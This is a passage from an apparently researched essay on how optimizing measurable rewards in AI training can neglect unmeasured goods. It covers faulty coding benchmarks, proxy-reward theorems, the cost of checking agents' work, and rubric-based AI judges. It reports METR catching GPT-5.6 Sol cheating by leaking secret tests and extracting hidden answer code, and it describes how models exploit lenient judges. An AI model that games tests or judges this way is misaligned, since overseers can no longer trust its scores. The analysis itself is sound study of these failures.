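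It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be chance. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the gap shrank.

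METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. They had one attempt each and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the faults, and newer models may do better. The study is strong evidence that test scores overstated how much of these models' code was usable without changes. It is only indirect evidence for premise 2, because it didn't compare models trained on tests with models trained in other ways and so can't show that training on tests caused the gap.

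An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, looked at harder changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed all of the human programmers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 changes and found none that a project could accept without more work. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time people had taken to do the tasks themselves.

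### Transfer between mathematics and conversation

DeepSeek's results suggest that skill gained on checkable tasks does not carry over fully to other work. During a stage of training that used mostly verifiable rewards, an early version of DeepSeek-R1 improved from 59.0 to 74.0 percent on AIME. On two benchmarks of open-ended requests, it rose from 50.1 to 55.8 on AlpacaEval and fell from 77.0 to 73.2 on Arena-Hard. In a later stage that added reward models for general requests, its scores rose to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and 92.3 on Arena-Hard, while its AIME score barely changed. Part of that gain may reflect the training design, since DeepSeek used Arena-Hard's prompt format to make the comparisons for one reward model.

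DeepSeek changed several things between stages, so its results do not isolate the cause. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a more controlled experiment, which first appeared in May 2026. They trained copies of one small model, with 4 billion parameters, using the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each time. They varied only the prompts (such as mathematics problems or open-ended chat) and the source of the reward (a verifier or a reward model). On the two open-ended benchmarks, an AI judge compared the model's replies with another model's, and the score is the percentage of wins:

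| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended (AlpacaEval) | Open-ended (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

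Training on chat improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did, although chat training used no answer key. Training on mathematics with a verifier also improved open-ended replies, but to a much lower level than training on chat did. Another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions from a range of subjects, did not close the gap, scoring 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

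Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may itself have learned something about correctness. The training may also have mostly brought out abilities the language model already had, since just 1,000 chat prompts raised its MATH500 score to 76.4, an increase of more than half the full gain. If so, the result may not hold for the much longer training that large companies do, where models have to learn to solve problems they could not before. On AIME, which has the hardest problems, training with a verifier was already slightly ahead.

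The open-ended scores should also be treated with caution because AI models assigned them. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the models in the same order but scored them much lower, giving the chat-trained model 21.9 on AlpacaEval and the mathematics-trained one 8.9. Both judges may favor the same qualities as the reward model, and as Wen and colleagues found, answers can win more approval without becoming more correct. The experiment does show that skill from checkable tasks carries over only in part. It also suggests that premise 2 should not be limited to verifiers. A reward model also produces scores automatically and at low cost, so developers can optimize hard for them even in conversation, though with less assurance that they are getting what they want.

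### When the verifier is wrong

Even in programming, the checks are not fully reliable. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4 percent of them had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems its model had trouble with, but the faulty problems number about 82, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500.

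The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of solving the problem. One problem's tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for behavior that wasn't part of the task. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

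OpenAI also found that every model it examined, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. The models' training data evidently included these problems, so a rising score could partly reflect memorization.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited it in July 2026 and withdrew the recommendation. Its automated review flagged 27.4 percent of the 731 public tasks as broken, human engineers put the figure at 34.1 percent, and OpenAI settled on about 30 percent. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* separately checked the whole set and considered 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some have tests so lax that incomplete work passes, and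 models may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Faults like these would do more damage in training than in a benchmark, because the model would learn from them. Suppose a lax test also passes one of the wrong answers in the group of 8 with 2 correct. The mean mark rises to 0.375 and all three passing answers score +1.29, so the training software reinforces the wrong answer exactly as much as the correct ones. An overly strict test pushes the model away from good work.

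Models can also attack the verifier. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using what Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts:

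| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, although the same model did the same tasks. METR relied partly on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. A program can record whether the model passed a test, but people had to decide whether it passed honestly.

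### Is more work becoming checkable?

Critics of premise 2 can argue that today's pattern is temporary. The experiment by Yin and colleagues shows at least some transfer from mathematics to conversation. In its 2025 update, METR observed that agents were making decent but incomplete progress on goals such as documentation. It thought agents might be improving on these goals about as fast as on the code itself, though they were still behind. The March 2026 trend figures are too uncertain to rule this out. If the rates are similar, the gap between checkable work and other work need not grow.

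People can also make a task more checkable. Wei points out that a little preparation, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests, can make thousands of later checks almost free. AI is beginning to do this preparation. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a system that builds practice tasks for models that operate ordinary software on a screen. Each task comes with a starting state, a finished state and a verifier R, which has to satisfy

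R(starting state) = 0 and R(finished state) = 1.

This rules out a verifier that passes everything or nothing, but it isn't enough. If the task is to save a sales report in a certain folder, a verifier that checks only for a file with the right name in that folder would meet both conditions, but it would also accept an empty file. The system therefore has a second stage that tests and repairs the verifiers. OpenAI likewise says AI helped it find benchmark faults that would once have been too expensive to look for.

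For work with no correct answer, developers are trying to learn what experts value. *Aligning Autoresearch* trains a reward on examples of expert writing, and other developers have AI judges grade answers against written criteria. These methods extend automated scoring to new kinds of work, but unlike a mathematics answer key, they provide only a proxy for quality. A model may learn to imitate the features of expert prose without producing worthwhile ideas.

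The case for wider checking is strongest for office and software tasks, where someone can describe the finished state in advance. It is weaker for goods such as a well-chosen career or a fair decision. No amount of AI help would let someone write an answer key for a choice between incommensurable careers. In other cases, such as Wei's diet example, an answer exists but takes years to appear.

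## What happens to unmeasured goods when measured ones are optimized

Most jobs combine work that is easy to check with work that is not. A teacher can spend an hour drilling pupils for an exam or explaining why a method works, and a school that looks only at marks may notice only the drilling. Premise 3 of the four-premise argument is that pursuing measured goods can reduce unmeasured ones. Economists and computer scientists have built models of when this happens and how much can be lost.

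### A worker with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied employers who pay people to do several things at once, some of them much harder to measure than others. A small example shows the main idea. Suppose a teacher divides 10 hours a week between exam practice, m, which the school measures, and explaining ideas, u, which it doesn't. The value of her week is

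value = √(m × u),

so neither kind of work is worth anything without the other. An even split gives √(5 × 5) = 5. If the school pays her only for exam practice and she cares only about pay, she spends all 10 hours on it, and the value is √(10 × 0) = 0.

A teacher who also cares about her pupils will give up less value. Suppose a unit of value matters as much to her as a unit of pay. She splits her time evenly when there is no bonus, but if she gets a bonus of 0.75 for each hour of exam practice, she spends 8 hours on it and 2 on explaining, and the value falls to 4.

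If we leave out risk, the model implies that

best bonus = value of an extra hour of m − (hours of u it displaces × value of an hour of u).

At the even split, an extra hour of either task is worth 0.5, and each hour of exam practice displaces one hour of explaining. The best bonus is therefore 0.5 − (1 × 0.5) = 0. Weak or no incentives are best when the unmeasured work matters a lot, the measured work crowds it out, and the worker will do some of it without extra pay. This could explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure part of the job well. Bonuses also make a worker's income depend partly on luck, which economists already saw as a reason to keep them weak.

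An employer can also assign the tasks to different people. If one teacher does only exam practice and another only explains, the value is √(10 × 10) = 10, the same as two teachers achieve by each splitting their week evenly. The school can then pay a bonus for exam practice without drawing anyone away from explaining. This works only if the two tasks can be separated.

Sometimes measured work helps unmeasured work. Suppose marking practice papers shows the teacher what confuses her pupils, so that each hour of exam practice also does as much good as half an hour of explaining. Ten hours of practice are then worth √(10 × 5) ≈ 7.1, compared with √(5 × 7.5) ≈ 6.1 for an even split, so paying only for exam practice becomes the best policy.

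The model therefore supports premise 3 only where the two kinds of work compete. Carrell and West's study of calculus professors, for example, gave good evidence that raising current scores brought no lasting gains, but much weaker evidence that it did harm. The organization's character also matters. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Wu (2025) on rules that reduce a broad aim to one test, such as a crash test for cars. Under such rules, organizations without strong internal agreement on their goals mostly worked toward the test and neglected the broader aim.

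### A proxy that leaves something out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the reward engineers give an AI system to an employment contract. No contract can cover everything, so economists study how to write good incomplete ones, and the paper urges AI researchers to do the same with rewards.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyze what an incomplete reward can do. In their model, a robot acts on behalf of a person who cares about several attributes of the world. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum level. The robot's proxy reward increases with some of these attributes and omits at least one.

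They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy counts, and get a higher score.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 2, diversity and wellbeing each start at 6, and none can fall below 0. The total is then 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, all four may reach 5, for a total of 20, the maximum. Anyone who checked at that point would think the proxy was working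 well. But the proxy score can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and diversity and wellbeing are 0. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

A second theorem shows that, for every proxy of this kind and any level of value, however bad, full optimization will leave total value at or below that level if the floor of any one omitted attribute is low enough. This guarantee holds exactly when the problem satisfies a condition called *compactness*. Roughly, this means that pushing the world further and further in one direction must eventually either exhaust the available resources or make the world worse than any chosen level.

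Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a simpler case to examine this theorem. People care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and total value is x + y. Resources limit them to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,

and the proxy counts only happiness. The result depends on where the world starts and how low beauty can go:

| Happiness and beauty at the start | Floor for beauty | Total value at the start | Total value at the end |
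|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 6 | 4.25 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 2 and 2 | −10 | 4 | −5.7 |

All three cases satisfy compactness, yet total value rises in the second because the floor stops the damage, so Neth considers the condition too weak to explain when proxies fail. He also considers it too strong, because it rules out any situation in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. If we rescale total value to run from 0 to 1, optimizing the proxy still leads to the same state, but compactness no longer holds. His alternative assumes that in the best achievable states, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. A robot that has driven them all to their floors therefore cannot have reached the best state. This conclusion is much weaker than unlimited harm, but it also requires weaker assumptions.

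Leaving out an attribute can even be harmless overall. In another of Neth's examples, total value is x + 2y, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy counts only y. Each unit of resources adds more value when put into y than into x, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes total value.

Premise 3 concerns the unmeasured good itself, and beauty falls to its minimum in every row of the table, even where total value rises. But this result depends largely on the model's assumptions. In the model, every increase in an omitted attribute uses resources that could have raised the proxy, which excludes cases like the practice papers, where one kind of work helps the other. The resource limit is also fixed, although economies can grow.

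Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to prevent the loss. If the robot must leave the omitted attributes exactly as they are, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. Such a robot is hard to build because its designers would have to protect many things they had not managed to write down. People can also keep revising the proxy to cover the attributes where extra resources would currently do the most good. This steadily improves outcomes if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react.

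Christiano expected that people would cope in roughly this way for a time. But the proof assumes that people can see the state of every attribute whenever they revise the proxy. If they can't tell how the community is doing, they won't know when to add its wellbeing to the proxy.

### Proxies that count everything badly

Neth points out that a proxy can fail even when it includes every attribute, because it may give them the wrong weights. It may also track something that is only correlated with what people care about. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study wrong weights in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Their *tradeoff proxies* increase with every attribute people care about, but the tradeoff rates between attributes differ from those people would choose.

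Cross and colleagues prove that if the attributes have upper and lower limits, each state in which no attribute can rise unless another falls has a tradeoff proxy that leads to it, including the one people like least. They imagine an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It could still end up serving as many meals as possible to customers who hate them. In Neth's example, the proxy 20x + y includes beauty but still drives it to zero, as does any proxy that gives happiness at least 19 times the weight of beauty.

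A proxy can also be right about almost everything and still lead to the worst outcome. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where two trains can each go straight or turn. People rate the outcome 0.9 if both go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one of them turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. An AI system that agrees with the first three ratings but gives the crash a 1 will choose the crash. In a version of their model with a continuous range of states, a proxy can match human values arbitrarily closely on average and still lead to the worst state.

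These theorems show that harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and that some of the proxies they construct are not very natural. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know which proxies training tends to produce. The results are still a good reason not to treat average agreement as proof of safety. Cross and colleagues also recommend designs that optimize less hard, which is similar to paying a teacher a weak bonus. One such design is a *quantilizer*, which picks from among the highest-scoring actions instead of always taking the best one.

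### The cost of checking what agents do

Two costs determine Catalini and colleagues' Δm, the share of tasks that AI agents can do affordably minus the share that people can affordably check:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × knowledge available to AI)

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 10. If a software test takes 6 minutes to show whether a program works, checking the program costs $100 × 0.1 ÷ 10 = $1. If an investment takes five years to succeed or fail, or about 10,000 working hours, checking it costs $100 × 10,000 ÷ 10 = $100,000. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay, even though the expert isn't working throughout it, because someone remains responsible for any mistake until it comes to light. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can often judge the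 outcome without waiting. Doubling computing power would halve the cost of automating either task but would not change the cost of checking it.

Agents take over a task when automating it costs less than paying a person. People can afford to check it when the cost is within their budget for checking. This gives four zones of work:

| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
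| **Agents are cheaper** | Safe industrial zone, such as code with good tests | Runaway risk zone, such as long-term investments chosen by agents |
| **People are cheaper** | Human artisan zone, such as fitting a kitchen | Pure tacit zone, such as mentoring a young colleague |

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use agents in the runaway risk zone anyway, because the firm keeps the savings while others bear much of the risk. One of their examples is a tutoring system that keeps students satisfied by quietly giving them answers, much as the ordinary chatbot did in the Turkish school trial.

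Δm can be a poor guide to the size of this zone. Suppose that of every 100 tasks, 40 are in the safe zone, 20 in the risk zone, 25 in the artisan zone and 15 in the tacit zone. Agents can affordably do 60 and people can affordably check 65, so Δm is −0.05, although agents could do 20 tasks that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that Δm can be negative and that the risk zone is a separate quantity. They still use Δm to predict how far agents will depart from what people want. In their model, alignment (the degree to which agents do what people intend, from 0 to 1) settles at

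T / (T + η × Δm),

where T is the time people spend on oversight, η is how quickly agents drift, and any negative Δm counts as zero. With some oversight, the economy in this example would therefore reach perfect alignment despite its 20 unchecked tasks. The formula makes sense only when Δm and the risk zone grow together, which Catalini and colleagues expect to happen as automation spreads.

### How expertise might erode

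People become experts largely by doing routine work, and this is often the easiest work to automate. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting shortage of future experts the *missing junior loop*. In the simple version of their model, experience settles at

(time spent on routine work + time spent on practice) ÷ rate at which experience fades.

If people spend half their time on routine work, none on deliberate practice, and lose 5 percent of their experience a year, the score settles at 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10. If agents do half of that routine work instead, the score falls to 5, and the cost of a check rises from $40 to $80. With a budget of $50, the task moves from the safe zone to the risk zone even though the agents have not changed. People could prevent this by spending the time they save on practice, perhaps in simulations that AI helps build.

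Current experts face what Catalini and colleagues call the *codifier's curse*. When a lawyer corrects a contract an AI agent drafted, her correction becomes training data that helps the next agent work without her. She gains little by refusing, because another lawyer will probably take the paid work.

There is some evidence that this process has started. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and others, which found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment fell mostly where people used AI mainly to replace work, and held steady or grew where they used it mainly to assist. The study can't show whether there will be fewer experts in fifteen years. The formula also treats every hour of routine work as equally instructive, but a trainee who spends a year formatting documents may lose very little when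 an agent takes over.

### What the economic model proves and assumes

Catalini and colleagues say they demonstrate that the measurability gap is "structurally widening". Their formulas imply that enough computing power will make every task cheap to automate, and that experience will fall if routine work disappears and nothing replaces it. But they assume both the formulas and a decline in people's routine work as agents improve, and they take wages, budgets for checking and the growth of computing power as given. The curves in their charts are illustrations, not estimates from data.

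In the model, the gap widens because more computing power lowers the cost of automation directly but lowers the cost of checking only if people use it to build better tools. Catalini and colleagues show that such tools, more practice, or laws that make firms pay for the harm they cause would all narrow the gap. Whether it widens or narrows therefore depends on which cost falls faster, which can't be determined from the model alone. The speed of the change is also in dispute. In a 2025 estimate that Catalini and colleagues cite, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by less than 0.53 percent over ten years, partly because AI has trouble learning tasks that lack an objective measure of success.

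The model is also weak evidence for premise 3, because it assumes the harm. It multiplies the amount of work agents do by the share nobody checks and by the degree of misalignment, then subtracts the result from what people can consume or invest. It is more useful for premise 4, because it identifies the costs researchers would have to track to find out whether checking is falling behind.

### Do human institutions already do this?

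Holmstrom and Milgrom were writing about people, and schools and firms neglected unmeasured work long before anyone trained an AI system. The forum post *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions why the problem should be worse with machine learning. It interprets Christiano as claiming that the advantage of easily measured goals is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions, and expresses doubt that the resulting danger is likely enough to worry about.

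One of its objections comes from history. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which people used with great success to solve a large class of optimization problems. When Dantzig tried it on his own diet, the computer's plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and followed a common-sense diet.

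Dantzig revised his proxy after each result, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend, and avoided harm because he could see that each menu was absurd before he ate it. People do not have to act on whatever an optimizer produces, but being able to reject a result protects them less when it looks sensible, like the faulty programs that evaluators approved in the study by Wen and colleagues, or when the harm takes years to appear.

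People and AI systems also differ in what limits the damage. The teacher with a bonus keeps explaining ideas because she cares about her pupils, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot optimizes only its proxy. Today's language models may fall somewhere in between, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing before anyone trains them on rewards. Catalini and colleagues call this benefit "inherited alignment". If it survives later training, a model may go on doing unmeasured work, as a conscientious employee does. But later training can apply far more pressure than an employer could. A school might try a few ways of raising its scores each year, while DeepSeek's verifiers marked more than 5 million answers in training a single model.

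Researchers could test the objection by giving people and AI systems the same job, rewarding both for the same measurable part of it, and comparing how much of the rest each leaves undone.

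## Using AI judgment as a measure

A school can't afford to give every pupil an hour-long oral exam every week, but a language model could question them all cheaply. Premise 4 of the four-premise argument is that AI widens the gap between measured and unmeasured goods faster than new measures close it. This premise would be much weaker if AI could provide the new measures itself, by grading a pupil's explanation or medical advice as well as a good examiner.

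### How an AI judge works

An *AI judge* is a language model that grades work, usually another model's. It can compare two answers and pick the better one, or score one answer at a time. A bare comparison doesn't show why one answer won, so developers often give the judge a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), the criteria should be explicit, organized, independent of one another and possible to check one by one.

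Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria.

The training software then uses this reward as it would use a verifier's mark. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

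One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table shows the rubric applied to two invented answers. The short one recommends about 150 mEq and explains the risk. The long one repeats the patient's data, calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving it all within four hours.

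| Criterion | Weight | Short, safe answer | Long, dangerous answer (strict judge) | Long, dangerous answer (lenient judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in four hours | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
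| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reward (total ÷ 5.3)** | | **0.49** | **0.32** | **0.51** |

The lenient judge gives the long, dangerous answer full credit for two criteria it only half meets, which puts it ahead of the safe answer. Even the strict judge gives the safe answer less than half marks, because that answer leaves out the calculation.

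### HealthBench and its successors

The best-known rubrics of this kind are in HealthBench (2025), a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. An AI judge grades the responses, so the scores are of little use unless the judge applies the criteria roughly as doctors would.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked this with a separate set of medical answers and about 3,200 verdicts from medical experts. They measured how well AI judges agreed with the experts using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal importance to getting "met" and "not met" right. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, scored 76.3, and three leading models scored between 79.7 and 80.9. These scores are within the range of agreement that HealthBench and a similar benchmark found between human graders.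 On single criteria applied to ordinary answers, then, a good AI judge agrees with experts about as well as they agree with one another.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
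| Rubric written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The AI-written rubrics did about as well as the human ones, but only when the AI had a good answer to work from. The test also resembles the training, since both score answers against rubric criteria, and in the main experiments GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both. On a multiple-choice science exam, a more independent check, rubric training beat training on overall ratings by up to 7 percent in relative terms, compared with 31 percent on HealthBench.

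Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, avoid using a judge during training. Beforehand, a language model picks out keywords from reference answers and writes small programs that check features such as length and formatting. The content score for each key point is then

longest run of matching keywords in the right order ÷ length of the longer keyword list,

where other words may come in between. If the reference has "partial correction", "150 mEq" and "four hours", and an answer has only the last two, it scores 2/3. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 39.8 on five open-ended benchmarks, compared with 37.3 for a reward model and 37.2 for a judge with rubrics.

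Keyword matching takes little compute, and a model can't raise its score by writing persuasively. But "never give 150 mEq in four hours" would also score 2/3, because the matching ignores "never". The method measures how closely a response resembles a good answer, so someone must already have a good answer. AI judges scored several of the benchmarks.

### Biases and shared errors

AI judges have known biases. A judge may favor whichever answer it reads first. Researchers can largely cancel this out by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. A judge may also favor writing that resembles its own, so Mahmoud and colleagues used judges from three companies.

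Length is harder to correct for because a longer answer may be better. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments, answers grew to 2.8 times their original length when a strong judge supplied the reward and 4.1 times when a weak one did. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a correction for length in a related kind of training. Win rates still fell when training went too far, and the correction may have made this worse.

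Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges were each right 80 percent of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 90 percent of the time. But when Mahmoud and colleagues counted a criterion as failed only if all three leading models rejected it, the combined verdicts scored 80.5 against the medical experts, no better than the best single model. On another set of answers, each of the three models agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97 percent of criteria. These results suggest that the models share many errors, although the combined verdicts required a unanimous vote to fail a criterion, not a majority, and some of the "errors" may be cases where experts themselves disagree.

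Weak and strong judges also made similar kinds of errors. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit that all three leading models withheld. In 36 percent, the answer met only part of a criterion, as in the bicarbonate example. In 35 percent, the judge credited something the answer had left unsaid, and in 29 percent it accepted something merely related to what the criterion asked for. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Language models did the classifying, so this evidence isn't fully independent either.

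### The over-optimization curve

A judge that is usually right can still fail once a model trains against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices, then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the smaller reward model's score kept rising.

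The simplest method they studied was *best-of-n*, in which a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favorite. The gold scores fitted

gain in gold score = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning they fitted

gain in gold score = d(α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the answers have moved from what the original model would write. The constant α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β reflects how quickly it starts to do harm. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gain peaks at d = α/(2β).

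If α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of about 150 answers gives d = 2 and a gain of 1, the most this reward model can provide. Choosing the best of 60,000 gives d ≈ 3.2 and a gain of only 0.66. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, which is good evidence that the fit wasn't luck. But the gold scores came from an AI model, so the curve shows how optimization departs from a larger model's judgments. Wen and colleagues provide more direct evidence about people, since their evaluators approved more answers after training although correctness barely changed.

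Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far developers can safely optimize when they have a limited number of comparisons between answers. In their model, the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and

gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this ceiling and may do harm. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling by only about 12 percent, and doubling what 1,000 comparisons allow would take roughly a trillion. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this shape explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation, though an AI model again supplied the gold scores.

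This result gives premise 4 some support. More computing power makes harder optimization easy, but if the comparisons have to come from people, the information that makes the optimization worthwhile grows much more slowly. Comparisons from an AI judge would be easy to collect, but a model trained on them would learn the judge's mistakes too.

### Better rubric scores and worse answers

Rubrics might seem safer than a single score because people can read them. Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether they are by training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model as the judge. They then had the three leading models apply the same rubrics to the results.

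With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, but the scores from the leading models soon leveled off. Early in the medical training, all three leading models rejected 39 percent of the criteria for which the trained model had newly earned credit, and by the end they rejected 65 percent. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the leading models rejected only 15 to 21 percent of new credit in medicine, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score held up.

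A better judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. The leading models compared medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. With the rubric in front of them, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers had changed as follows:

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Change |
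|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The criteria probably explain this. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent rewarded them for being correct or leaving things out. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way an answer could mislead. Gunjal and colleagues had earlier faced the same difficulty. Removing the criteria about pitfalls from their AI-written rubrics made no difference to the model's score, perhaps because the AI could not predict which mistakes mattered.

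No doctor graded these before-and-after answers, so the disagreement is between two kinds of AI judgment. The instructions for judging without a rubric also included marking down long lists that contain errors, which biases the comparison against the trained model. Still, the same models gave opposite verdicts with and without the rubric, so at least one of the two methods is a poor measure of quality.

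Researchers are working on fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria during training so that the model doesn't keep optimizing for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to fix faulty rubrics before training starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant biases in a judge and observe when a model begins to exploit them. They therefore know the judge's planted faults in advance, unlike researchers who study ordinary judges.

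### The moral graph

Doctors largely agree on how to treat acidosis, but people disagree about what a good answer to some other questions would be. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposed a way to collect people's values on such questions and combine them into a *moral graph*. In one of its test questions, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks a chatbot what to do.

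The process has three steps:

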